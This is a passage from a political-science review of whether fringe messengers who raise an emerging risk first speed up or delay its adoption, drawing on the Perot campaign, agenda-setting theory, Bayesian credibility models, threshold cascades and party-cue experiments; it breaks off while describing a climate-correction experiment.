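# What happens to an emerging risk issue when fringe messengers champion it first

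## The question, the terms and the measures of uptake

Ross Perot, a Texas billionaire who had never held public office, ran as an independent in the 1992 United States presidential election and won about 19% of the vote. He campaigned for a balanced federal budget and against the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), a deal with Canada and Mexico that he said would eliminate American jobs. Riedl, in *How Did The Budget Get Balanced In The Late 1990s?*, recounts that the winner, Bill Clinton, made deficit reduction a centrepiece of his first budget, that the Republicans then took the House of Representatives on a promise to balance the budget within seven years, and that the budget was balanced by 1998. Irwin (2017), in *From Globalization to Polarization, 1992-2017*, describes Perot as the public face of the campaign against NAFTA after the election, but the House approved the agreement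 in November 1993 by 234 votes to 200.

Warnings about new dangers often come first from people like Perot, or from activists, amateurs, eccentrics and minor candidates with much less money and fame. Does a danger's early association with such people affect whether parties, experts and governments later take it seriously, and how soon?

One answer is that fringe support delays an issue's uptake, because people judge a claim partly by who makes it. Political scientists call information about who holds a view a source cue, and people use it as a shortcut in place of examining the view itself. Someone who hears that a colleague with terrible taste loves a restaurant has received a negative source cue, and may eat elsewhere without looking at the menu. An official who first hears of a danger from a supposed crank may likewise dismiss the warning without examining it.

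Another answer is that fringe champions speed up an issue's uptake, because somebody has to raise a subject before anyone respectable can adopt it, and people with no reputation to protect risk less by going early. On this view, they help with agenda setting, the process by which some problems receive public and official attention and others do not. They may also make more moderate advocates look reasonable by comparison. That is one form of the radical flank effect, the change in support for a movement's moderates caused by the presence of its radicals. The effect can also be negative, with the radicals discrediting everyone near them.

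The first messenger may matter much less than events and the response of established politicians. An established party facing an outsider's issue can accommodate it (move towards it), dismiss it (ignore it) or oppose it (campaign against it). The outsider is often a niche party, a small party built around an issue that the larger ones had neglected. *Three's a Crowd*, Rapoport and Stone's study of the Perot movement, finds that American third parties regularly do very well in one election and disappoint in the next, because one or both major parties have absorbed their voters in between. If this is right, what happens to an issue depends largely on whether a major party wants those voters.

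### Emerging risks and fringe messengers

An emerging risk issue is a claimed danger that is not yet a regular subject of party competition or government policy. The definition includes false alarms because a study limited to warnings that came true would leave out the cases in which officials were right to ignore the messenger.

A fringe messenger is a person or group whom most of the relevant audience regards as lacking standing, expertise or respectability when they speak, even if they are later proved right. The classification depends on the audience, since a speaker whom voters admire may have no standing among specialists, and the reverse happens at least as often.

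A messenger can be "fringe" in several ways, which need not occur together. Some messengers are unpopular, or lack the training or experience the audience expects. Some make demands far from current policy. Others make modest demands but use tactics most people reject, such as blocking roads. Some stand outside the party system.

Perot was fringe in some respects but not in others. He was plainly outside the parties, but he was not unpopular: according to DPLA's *Ross Perot and the Reform Party, 1992 and 1996*, he briefly led both major candidates in June 1992 with 39% in the polls. He had no record in government, yet Pew Research Center's *1993* (1992), a poll summary issued six days before the vote, found that a significant number of voters thought him the most capable candidate on several issues he had brought into focus. His tactics were mostly television appearances and petitions. His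 volunteers gathered 5.3 million signatures to put him on the ballot, according to *The Third-Party Dynamic* (Denison, 2006), a review of Rapoport and Stone's book. His demand for a balanced budget was hardly extreme, since Congress had already passed several deficit-reduction laws. An early climate researcher was in nearly the opposite position, obscure to almost everyone but not disliked, and often well qualified.

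The distinction matters because each condition would hurt the issue in a different way. When people dislike a messenger, they use that dislike as a cue for judging the message. A lack of credentials may keep specialists from reading the argument, however much the public likes the speaker. Messengers outside the parties mainly lack votes in the legislature, which a sympathetic member can supply. An experiment on protesters whom the public dislikes is therefore weak evidence about how an issue would fare if an unknown scientist raised it.

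### Attention, agreement and policy

Mainstream uptake means that established parties, leading experts or governments adopt an issue. Its three parts need separate measures: how much attention the issue gets, how many people agree with the warning, and what governments do about it.

Attention is close to what political scientists call salience, which is how important people or parties consider an issue, regardless of which side they take. A tenant may have a firm opinion about the colour of the stairwell but still think mostly about the rent. Researchers can measure salience for parties by counting how much of a manifesto deals with a subject. For the public, they usually use an open question that George Gallup developed in the 1930s, which asks people to name the most important problem facing the country. Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 American adults this question in July 2026 and allowed more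 than one answer. About 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% named immigration, 2% named the federal deficit, and nobody named foreign trade.

These figures are easy to over-read. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that the question mixes up two things, an issue's importance and the degree to which it is currently a problem. In his model each person gives an issue a weight, *b*. The size of the problem is the distance |*S* − *Q*| between what the person wants, *S*, and what policy or events deliver, *Q*. In the simplest version an issue's score is the product

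*b* × |*S* − *Q*|

and the person names whichever issue scores highest. Suppose a voter gives pandemic preparedness a weight of 0.5 and fuel prices a weight of 0.2, and is 1 point from satisfied on pandemics but 4 points from satisfied on fuel. The scores are 0.5 and 0.8. The voter answers "fuel prices" while caring more about pandemics.

An issue can therefore rise in the polls because it got worse, or because some other problem went away, with no change in how much anyone cares about it. Wlezien's data fit the first explanation, since between 1973 and 2000 Americans named the economy more often when leading economic indicators weakened. Asking about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not help much. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) found that answers to the two questions were strikingly similar,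 and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

Emerging risks are also harder to measure because they lie mostly in the future, while Gallup's question is about today. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, tested how much this matters. In September 2009 they randomly assigned 906 members of a national panel to one of four wordings of the question and recorded the first problem each person mentioned.

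| What respondents had to name | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, country, today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem, world, today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem, world, in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious problem, world, in the future, if nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey two months later found much the same gap, 2% against 21%. The last wording practically leads people to think of disasters, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the true one. But the traditional wording can give a future danger a score near zero even when many people worry about it, so a low score is weak evidence that a warning has failed. A change in the score over several years under the same wording is more informative.

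Pollsters measure agreement by naming a subject and asking for a view. A majority can agree with a view about an issue that few people would name as their top concern. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports an October 2026 survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 64% of Americans took that position. In Gallup's July poll, under half a percent had named the advancement of computers or technology as the country's top problem. The comparison is rough, because the months differ and Gallup's published list has no separate category for AI, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap.

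Agreement is also easy to express. In the telephone survey by Yeager and colleagues, 76% of respondents wanted the federal government to put "a lot" or "a great deal" of effort into serious future problems, but the question did not mention taxes or competing uses for the money. Experts can disagree with the public, so their agreement needs separate evidence, such as surveys of a profession or joint statements. More than three hundred economists signed a petition in favour of NAFTA, Irwin notes, so Perot's warning about trade had little support among specialists at the time.

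Policy is the easiest of the three to document because laws have dates, legislators' votes are recorded, and budgets contain sums. It is harder to judge how far a law meets a campaign's demands. A government may pass a weak measure to quiet a campaign, or borrow its slogans and leave out its main demand. Co-optation means taking over a movement's language or part of its programme in a way that weakens the movement, and it is indistinguishable from success in a simple count of laws.

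How hard it is to move from agreement to policy depends partly on the kind of issue. *Party strategies* (Magyar, Wagner and Zur, 2023) explains a distinction that the political scientist Donald Stokes drew in 1963 between valence issues, where nearly everyone shares the goal and rivals compete over who is more competent to reach it, and positional issues, where people want different things. All voters prefer a strong economy, for example, which makes it a valence issue, but whether to strengthen it by raising or cutting taxes and benefits is positional. Competition over competence also leads to issue ownership, which means that the public links an issue with one party or group, or thinks that party best able to handle it.

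Most emerging risks begin as valence issues, since nobody favours a pandemic or an asteroid strike. They become positional once someone proposes a remedy with drawbacks. This may partly explain why Perot's two causes fared so differently. Hardly anyone defends large deficits as such, whereas NAFTA had organised supporters and opponents from the start. If so, the contrast is better evidence about the issues than about Perot.

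### The missing comparison

The effect of a fringe first champion is the difference between how an issue fares when an outsider raises the danger first and how the same issue would fare if a former defence secretary or a national academy did. Only one of these happens, so nobody can observe the difference directly. This is the counterfactual problem, and studying a single case in more detail does not solve it.

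Comparisons between issues can mislead because messengers do not choose issues at random. Established politicians tend to pass over dangers that look remote, uncertain or expensive to prevent, which leaves those dangers to outsiders. Such issues would probably advance slowly whoever raised them, so outsiders' issues could have a poor record even if nobody discounted them because of who raised them. The bias can also run in the other direction. Ambitious outsiders look for worries that the public already has, and an issue's quick rise then owes more to the existing worry than to the outsider. Some cases are also missing because historians seldom write about warnings that everyone ignored.

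Different kinds of evidence address different parts of this problem. Theory supplies possible mechanisms and testable predictions. Experimenters come closest to producing the missing history. They give the same message to randomly chosen groups and vary only the speaker, so a difference in opinion beyond what chance would produce must come from the speaker. They usually measure individuals' opinions a few minutes later, though, rather than a party's programme ten years later. Party records cover many countries over decades, so researchers can compare what followed when established parties accommodated, dismissed or opposed a newcomer's issue. But those parties chose their responses for their own reasons, often because they could already see which way voters were moving. Case histories are even weaker at isolating a cause, but they can establish the sequence of events, including who read the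 warning, who repeated it, and whether the law came before or after the disaster.

A case history is of use here only if it can answer four questions:

1. Who spoke first?
2. Were they fringe, and in what sense?
3. What changed, and when?
4. What else could explain the change?

The first question alone raises a problem for the Perot story. According to Riedl, the deficit became a leading issue in American politics after it peaked at 6% of GDP in 1983. Labour unions were fighting the proposed talks with Mexico in 1991, before Perot was a candidate. He amplified both issues but originated neither, so his case is evidence about how a prominent outsider affects a warning already in circulation.

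The end date matters as much, because it can change whether an issue counts as taken up. Opposition to NAFTA failed in 1993, but Donald Trump used anti-NAFTA rhetoric in his winning 2016 campaign. *Ross Perot* (2025), an opinion essay in the Virginia Review of Politics, argues that Trump learned from Perot to bring such a message into a major party.

The last question is usually the hardest. For example, it is hard to credit the deficit's critics with the balanced budget of 1998. Riedl attributes roughly 60% of the budget's improvement between 1992 and 2000 to the economy, about a quarter to lower defence spending after the Cold War, and only about a tenth to Clinton's 1993 tax increases. Joyce and Meyers (2001), in *Budgeting during the Clinton Presidency*, give politicians more credit, citing the deficit deals of 1990, 1993 and 1997 alongside the strong economy. However, the 1990 deal came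 two years before Perot ran.

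## Theories of how issues reach the agenda and why the speaker matters

Most problems never get a government's attention, whoever raises them, because officials have time for only a few. Scholars of agenda setting try to explain which problems get that time, but their theories mostly leave aside whether anyone believes the speaker. Economists and political scientists have modelled that question separately, as a problem of inference. A person may also believe a warning but keep quiet about it, which researchers have tried to explain with models of reputation.

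### Agenda setting

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many people get involved in it. Suppose a factory and a household downstream disagree about a smell in the water. The factory has lawyers and will probably win if the dispute stays between the two of them. If the household gets the whole town interested, the balance changes, because the newcomers are unlikely to divide evenly. The weaker side therefore has a reason to widen the conflict, and the stronger side to keep it private. *E. E. Schattschneider*, a later essay on the book, describes this as a struggle between the "privatization" and "socialization" of issues.

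Schattschneider's theory implies that people with little standing should go public, since they would lose a private argument. But widening a conflict helps them only if the newcomers take their side. A messenger whom the public dislikes may attract more opponents than supporters, and the theory gives no way to predict which will happen.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers more on timing. Kingdon divided policymaking into three "streams" that run largely independently. The problem stream contains the conditions officials think they should address. The policy stream contains the proposals specialists draft and revise, often for years before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream includes elections, changes of personnel and the public mood. In a review of research based on this framework, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a policy window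 as an often fleeting opportunity to join the three streams. The people who join them, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, put time, money and reputation into a proposal and try to attach it to whatever problem currently worries officials.

A proposal usually has to exist before the policy window opens, because attention moves on before anyone can write one from scratch. A group of amateurs might spend ten years on a plan for stockpiling vaccines that no official reads. If an outbreak then begins and the health minister needs a plan within days, theirs may be the only one available. On this account, the ten years of neglect are poor evidence that the group's low standing did any harm, since officials might have left a national academy's plan unread for just as long.

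Low standing could still matter once the policy window opens. Policy entrepreneurs need officials to listen to them, and a fringe group has little reputation to draw on. Kingdon's framework therefore suggests that outsiders write the proposal and someone with better access takes it into government. If this happened, parts of the outsiders' text should appear in the eventual law, probably under someone else's name. The outsiders may also get their problem onto the agenda and then lose the argument over the remedy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts a policy idea as successful only when a government selects it over competing alternatives and formally adopts it.

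Kingdon's framework is hard to prove wrong. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argues that its concepts are flexible enough to fit most situations. This makes the framework popular, but it is also a weakness because most scholars apply it superficially. After the fact, a researcher can nearly always find a policy window that opened and a policy entrepreneur who was active at the time. The framework is more useful when someone specifies in advance what sort of event would open a window.

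Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), tried to explain why policy on most subjects barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner, 2006) describes the same pattern. The explanation depends on the policy image, meaning how people understand and discuss an issue, and on the institution that handles it. As long as everyone regards a subject as technical, a few specialists can manage it in one agency with little interference. If the image changes, other institutions take an interest. Their attention brings in people who see the subject differently, which attracts more attention, and the old arrangement can collapse quickly.

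According to the review of the 1993 book in Choice (1993), a journal for librarians, a new image must present the issue as a public matter and as something that human action can change. For example, a flood needs a policy response if people blame it on a neglected dam rather than on bad luck.

Policy change can begin outside national government. Baumgartner and Jones give two American examples in *Policy Dynamics*. The states led welfare reform, and most of the action on tobacco came from new legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted. Others copied these local decisions until they added up to large national changes. Neither example involves a fringe messenger, though, because state governments and attorneys general have legal powers. An activist with the same idea would have needed an official willing to use it.

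Under the theory of policy images, early champions can also do lasting harm. If the first people to discuss a danger are eccentrics, the subject may come to seem eccentric, and a respected scientist who takes it up later must first explain why it deserves serious attention before presenting the evidence. Images are usually stable, so this could delay the issue for decades, although they sometimes change suddenly, in which case the handicap could disappear within months. A long quiet period therefore doesn't show whether the eccentrics harmed the issue or kept it alive. Better evidence would be how journalists and officials described the subject over time, and whether their descriptions changed before or after respectable people adopted it.

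### Credibility as inference

A listener who cannot check a warning directly can still ask how often this speaker gives warnings, and how often they turn out to be right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, turns those rates into a new degree of belief. Let *p* be the probability that the listener gives the danger beforehand. Let *h* be the chance that the speaker warns if the danger is real, and *f* the chance that the speaker warns if it is not. After a warning, the listener's belief should be

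*ph* / [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real. A habitual alarmist warns 90% of the time when a danger is real and 60% of the time when it is not. For a cautious insider, perhaps a senior engineer at the company concerned, those rates are 50% and 2%.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
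|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual alarmist | 90% | 60% | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| Cautious insider | 50% | 2% | 56.8% | 2.6% |

The alarmist catches far more of the real dangers than the insider does but is much less persuasive, because persuasiveness depends on the ratio of *h* (the chance of a warning when the danger is real) to *f* (the chance of a warning when it is not). That ratio is 1.5 for the alarmist and 25 for the insider. Listeners may discount the alarmist's warnings without being prejudiced or lazy, because a warning from someone who nearly always warns contains little information.

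However, if the listener relies on inference alone, these assumptions imply that a fringe champion who speaks first helps the issue slightly. The alarmist's warning raises belief only from 5% to 7.3%, but any speaker who warns more often about real dangers than about imaginary ones would raise it at least a little. If the insider later reaches the same conclusion independently, the listener should end up at about 66%, compared with 57% if the alarmist had never spoken.

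A warning should lower belief in a risk, however, if the speaker is more likely to warn when there is nothing to fear than when there is, as someone paid to distract the public might be. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) models a similar case in elections, where a suspicious voter who likes a candidate can rationally come to like them more after receiving negative information about them. This probably describes few fringe messengers, most of whom are sincere but quick to raise the alarm.

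A more common exception arises when a listener hears the alarmist and notices that the insider has said nothing. If the insider has considered the danger, that silence is also evidence, and the warning and the silence together leave the listener's belief at about 3.9%, lower than where it started. The whole fall comes from the insider's silence, though the alarmist's warning would appear to have backfired. If the insider has never heard of the danger, the silence is not evidence and the listener's belief should stay at 7.3%.

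When a first champion does an issue real harm, then, the cause generally has to include something besides what people infer from the champion's record. It might be a lasting image, plain dislike of the messenger, or the consequences for other people of being seen to agree.

### Biased advisers and unlikely converts

The ratio in the example also explains why a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) models a rational decision maker who has to rely on imperfect advice. Under certain reasonable conditions, such a person should seek sources that share their leanings, even if biased advice is no easier to get than any other kind and they don't enjoy being agreed with.

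A numerical example shows how a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. An official thinks there is a 5% chance that a new chemical is dangerous, and will restrict it only if that figure passes 50%. A neutral toxicologist warns about 80% of dangerous chemicals and 20% of safe ones, so a warning raises the official's belief to only 17%, and the official does nothing. A chemist who favors the industry warns about only 30% of dangerous chemicals, but about only 1% of safe ones. Although the chemist misses 70% of dangerous chemicals, a warning from the chemist raises the official's belief to 61%, and the official restricts the chemical.

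Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. For emerging risks, this suggests that a warning should carry most weight when it comes from somebody who would rather not give it, such as an industry's own scientist. By the same reasoning, listeners should be considerably reassured when a person who worries about everything says that a particular technology is safe.

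All of this assumes that listeners know the adviser's leanings, but they often do not, particularly when the speaker is obscure. An unknown amateur has no track record, so listeners have to guess those leanings from dress, credentials or friends, and they may mistake a careful person for an alarmist.

A policymaker may need advisers to persuade others as well as to inform the policymaker. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) extends Calvert's model to a minister whose project needs parliament's approval. Each person's benefit from the project is a personal leaning plus an unknown amount, *e*, which is the same for everyone and lies between −*t* and *t*. An adviser learns *e* and recommends the project if *e* plus the adviser's own leaning, *a*, is positive. Listeners who hear a recommendation can therefore infer that *e* is greater than −*a* and that its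 average value is (*t* − *a*)/2.

If *t* is 10 and the member of parliament with the deciding vote has a leaning of −4, that member will support the project only if they expect *e* to be above 4. A recommendation from an enthusiast with a leaning of 8 implies an average *e* of 1, which is too low, while one from an adviser with a leaning of 0 implies an average of 5, which is enough. An adviser with a leaning of 10 or more would always recommend the project, so their recommendation gives no information about *e*. Letterie and Swank conclude that a minister who only wants to learn should consult an adviser who shares that minister's leaning, but a minister who must win over a sceptical parliament should choose an adviser closer to parliament's view.

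Fringe campaigners for a new safety law may be right about the danger, but a sceptical legislator knows that they would have supported the law whether or not the danger was real.

Knowledge can make up for some bias. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) considers a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful. The leader replaces the informed adviser only if the bias grows further. By this reasoning, an outsider who knows more than the officials may get a hearing despite strong views, provided the officials can recognise that knowledge.

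Politicians can also be unlikely messengers. Richard Nixon built his career on anti-communism and then, as president, opened relations with communist China. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, explain how a government can gain more support by proposing a policy that is less typical of it. Voters know less than the government about the state of the world and do not fully know its ideology, so they have to work out whether a proposal is a response to circumstances or something the government always wanted.

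The following example shows how the inference works, leaving out the government's electoral calculations for simplicity. Suppose policy towards a rival country runs from −10 (most conciliatory) to +10 (most hostile). The typical voter wants 0 in ordinary circumstances. A dovish party usually stands at −5 and a hawkish party at +5, and voters attribute half of any departure from a party's usual position to circumstances.

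Now a government proposes −4. If the dovish party is in government, the proposal is 1 point more hostile than its usual position, so voters conclude that circumstances justify a shift of half a point towards hostility. They now want +0.5, and the proposal looks much too soft. If the hawkish party makes the same proposal, it has moved 9 points towards conciliation, so voters conclude that circumstances justify a shift of 4.5 points in that direction. They now want −4.5, and the proposal looks about right.

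In an earlier version of the paper, Cukierman and Tommasi (1995) give other examples, including Menachem Begin, the hawkish Israeli prime minister who returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt in exchange for peace, and Carlos Menem, whose traditionally interventionist Peronist party carried out free-market reforms in Argentina. For their argument to apply, the change should be large and rare, it should need majority support, and voters should have to judge it before they can see the results. Moderate right-wing policies still come more often from right-wing parties, and only extreme ones come more often from the left. Even that tendency has exceptions, such as Margaret Thatcher, who was expected to favour privatisation and privatised a great deal of British industry.

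Strict regulation of a new danger fits these conditions fairly well. If the model applies, such regulation should gain the most support when a party that usually opposes regulation proposes it. But the model requires a government that knows more than the voters, which may not be true when a danger is so new that officials are also guessing.

Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish issues that depend on information, on which everyone could in principle agree, from issues that depend on values, on which they could not. Voters do not know which kind they are facing, and a right-wing president can credibly signal that a left-wing policy is desirable. For a new danger, this kind of endorsement should help most while people disagree about whether the danger exists, and less when they disagree about how much prosperity to give up for safety. That second question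 depends on values, and the opinion of someone who breaks with their own side is no better on it than anyone else's.

### Reputation and cascades

People who find a warning persuasive do not always say so. A scientist may worry about looking foolish, and a politician may wait until a few colleagues have spoken. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter built a simple model of such decisions. Each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a riot, but he intended the model to cover strikes, voting and any other choice between two options whose advantages and disadvantages depend on how many others have already chosen.

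Granovetter describes a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before a person joins. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. Now the first person riots alone, because everyone else needs at least two others to act first. Newspapers would probably describe a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the crowds differ by only one person's threshold.

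A small change to the model can represent a fringe messenger. Suppose the act is publicly endorsing a warning, and the person with threshold 0 has such a bad reputation that everyone else wants one more person to have endorsed it before they join in. The other thresholds are now 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 100. Nobody's opinion of the danger has changed, but the cascade stops at one person because everyone else is waiting for at least two endorsements.

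One respected recruit can get a stalled issue spreading again. How far it spreads depends on where the recruit comes from and how much weight other people give to the endorsement.

| What happens | How many of the 100 endorse the warning |
|---|---|
| An acceptable first speaker | 100 |
| A disreputable first speaker, who raises every other threshold by one | 1 |
| The same, but the person whose threshold is now 50 decides to join anyway | 50 |
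| The same recruit, whom everyone else counts as two people | 100 |

In the third row, the recruit fills the gap at the beginning of the queue but leaves a new one in the middle. The cascade stops at 50 people because the next person will join only after 51 others have. Granovetter counts some people double to represent the influence of friends, and this is also a reasonable way to represent respect. A recruit who counts double fills both gaps. An ordinary recruit would also fill both if they had the highest threshold in the group, which means everyone expected them to join last.

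These results depend heavily on the evenly spaced thresholds. If nine more people with a threshold of 0 had joined the original 100, all 109 would have endorsed the warning, even with a disreputable first speaker who raised everyone else's threshold by one. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people joined until the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, when the number jumped to nearly 100. Real thresholds are hard to observe, so nobody can say how close a particular community of scientists or legislators is to such a jump.

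Chance matters as well. Granovetter imagines a large city with evenly spread thresholds, where each crowd is a random sample of 100 people. About 37% of crowds would contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% would stop at one rioter. In about half of all cases, almost nothing would happen, even though the city's population could produce a full riot. So when one issue takes off and another does not, private support for them may have been nearly the same, and the difference may have had little to do with who spoke first.

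Granovetter's model takes people's preferences as given. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, consider how beliefs and public statements change together. They start from the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In an availability cascade, each public expression of alarm makes the danger easier to recall and therefore more plausible to the next person, who may express alarm in turn. Some people join because they take others' belief as evidence (an informational cascade), while others join to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately think (a reputational cascade). The two usually occur together.

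Reputational pressure can also hold a warning back. Kuran and Sunstein ask readers to suppose that global warming is serious but that people who emphasise it "get treated as fanatics". Those who privately agree may then hide their opinion, "thus delaying the emergence of a critical mass for action". This is the clearest account in these theories of how a fringe association could slow an issue down. The delay could happen even if everyone judged the evidence correctly, because people may not want to be associated with those raising the issue.

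Fear of ridicule also changes how listeners should interpret an expert's silence. The insider in the earlier example warned about half of all real dangers. Suppose fear of ridicule reduces this to 10% and false alarms in proportion, from 2% to 0.4%. A warning would still raise belief to 57%, but the insider would give one only a fifth as often. Silence would lower belief from 5% to about 4.5%, instead of to 2.6%. Listeners who do not realise that the insider is afraid will find the silence too reassuring and underestimate the danger.

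Kuran and Sunstein note that some people treat public disapproval as a reward, particularly if it brings them admiration or leadership within a dissident group. Such people are natural first movers. Their group can also have its own cascade, in which members become increasingly convinced while outsiders pay no attention. A speaker's resources also matter, separately from their credibility. Kuran and Sunstein argue that a rich person's stated opinion puts more pressure on others than a poor person's because the rich person has more means to reward and punish. By that reasoning, a billionaire like Perot should have found it much easier than an unknown campaigner to get other people to repeat his warnings.

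Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They can do a public service by drawing attention to a neglected problem or by speaking up when others are hiding their real views. However, *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* is mostly about false or exaggerated alarms. Its main cases include Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to an old chemical dump, and Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. Kuran and Sunstein argue that public fear in both cases went well beyond the scientific evidence. As alarm grew at Love Canal, sceptical residents would have met fewer and fewer people willing to voice similar doubts, and officials risked seeming heartless if they asked for more research.

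Nothing in the process tests whether the danger is real. If four people accept a claim because a friend did, an observer sees five believers but has evidence from only one. Endorsements by eminent people can have the same problem, since several who sign a statement after reading one another's names provide less evidence than the same number who reached their conclusions separately. Kuran and Sunstein add that a small shock may reverse a belief that spreads on so little information. They recommend "circuit breakers", such as peer review and cost-benefit analysis, to slow government responses to scares. These would also slow the response to a true warning, which is a drawback if the danger is close.

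### Where the predictions conflict

The three approaches make different predictions about an issue that a fringe messenger raises first.

| Approach | Effect of the fringe messenger | When uptake should come | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Keeps a proposal ready, but may fix an unhelpful image | After an event, or when another institution takes up the issue | Uptake that follows a change of speaker, with no event, change of image or new institution |
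| Inference | Raises belief slightly, or not at all | When a credible or unlikely speaker gives the same warning | A respected speaker who persuades fewer people because a fringe speaker came first |
| Reputation | Makes others less willing to agree in public | Suddenly, once a few respected people have spoken | Experts who are as sceptical in anonymous surveys as they are in public |

The theories disagree most about what happens when a respected speaker repeats a fringe messenger's warning. If listeners only draw inferences from each speaker's record, the fringe messenger's earlier support should do no harm and may help a little. If that support has given the subject a bad image, the respected speaker should persuade fewer people than they would have on a fresh topic. Researchers could test this by giving one group both warnings in sequence and another group only the respected speaker's.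 Comparing a disliked speaker with a respected one cannot show which theory is right, because all of them predict that the respected speaker will persuade more people.

The theories also have conflicting implications for the fringe group itself. Schattschneider's theory implies that the group should seek publicity, since outsiders lose when a conflict stays small. The threshold model implies that it should quietly recruit a respected supporter before going public, at least where the first speaker's reputation would put others off. In Kingdon's theory, either strategy may fail until an event opens a policy window, and the group might do better to work on its proposal.

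The inference and reputational models also differ on how to interpret experts' silence. In an inference model, it is a sign that they have looked at the danger and found little to worry about, while in a reputational model many of them may be worried but waiting for others to speak up. An anonymous survey of those experts, taken before any prominent colleague has spoken, would help distinguish the two explanations.

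## Experiments on disliked messengers and radical activists

Dislike of a speaker might hurt a warning's reception more than the speaker's poor record would. If listeners judged the warning only by that record, they would find it less persuasive but would rarely turn against it. Most experiments on this question use American voters, with the leader of the rival party as the disliked speaker.

### Speakers from the other side

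In *Polarizing Cues*, Nicholson (2012) ran survey experiments on immigration reform and housing foreclosures during the 2008 presidential campaign. A control group read only a description of each policy, while other groups also learned that either Barack Obama or John McCain supported it (both did). Neither candidate's endorsement increased support within his own party, but each made the other party's supporters more likely to oppose the policy. An experiment with President George W. Bush gave the same result. In a 2014 summary of the work, published under the same title by the American Journal of Political Science, Nicholson warns that presidents will probably meet opposition to their proposals simply because of their party.

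Most other researchers have found a smaller gap between the support an issue loses from a disliked champion and the support it gains from a popular one. Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, notes that two decades of experiments have repeatedly shown a party's endorsement raising support among its own voters and lowering it among the other side's. The strength of these effects depends on the issue. In one experiment that Coppock reanalysed, party endorsements clearly changed opinions on one policy out of four and had little effect on the rest.

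People can even move towards a rival leader's position. Hertz (2021), in *How Sensitive are Partisans to Out-Party Cues?*, told 1,210 Democrats and Republicans what minimum wage Nancy Pelosi and Mitch McConnell, the leading Democrat and Republican in Congress, supposedly favoured. The figures varied at random, and participants then named the wage they wanted. Their answer rose by 22 cents for every extra dollar their own party's leader favoured, and by the same amount for every extra dollar the rival leader favoured. On national security spending, only their own party's leader made a difference, and only after Hertz removed extreme answers.

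Hertz's results may differ from Nicholson's partly because the studies asked different types of question. Nicholson's participants said whether they supported a policy, whereas Hertz's gave a number. Someone with no firm idea of the right minimum wage might treat any politician's figure as a hint about what is reasonable.

People also depend less on endorsements when they know what a policy would do. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes research by Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay, who found that clear information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference. This is a reason to expect messengers to matter more for an emerging risk than for the minimum wage, since few people know much about the risk or its remedy.

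Even so, people can still be persuaded by arguments from an unwelcome source. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) tested 48 messages on 24 issues. Some participants learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position, but the messages persuaded them about as much as they persuaded the others. A good argument from an outsider may therefore still persuade people whose party leader opposes it, provided that they read it.

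Party leaders are an imperfect substitute for fringe messengers, though. They are famous and have millions of admirers, and voters can guess much more about a policy from a particular leader's support than from an obscure amateur's.

### Unexpected speakers on climate change

Political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs tested the opposite case, a speaker whose own side usually rejects the message. They describe a pilot with 970 people and a larger experiment with 1,338 in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018). All participants read an article in which a Republican politician disputed the scientific consensus on climate change. Some then read a correction attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

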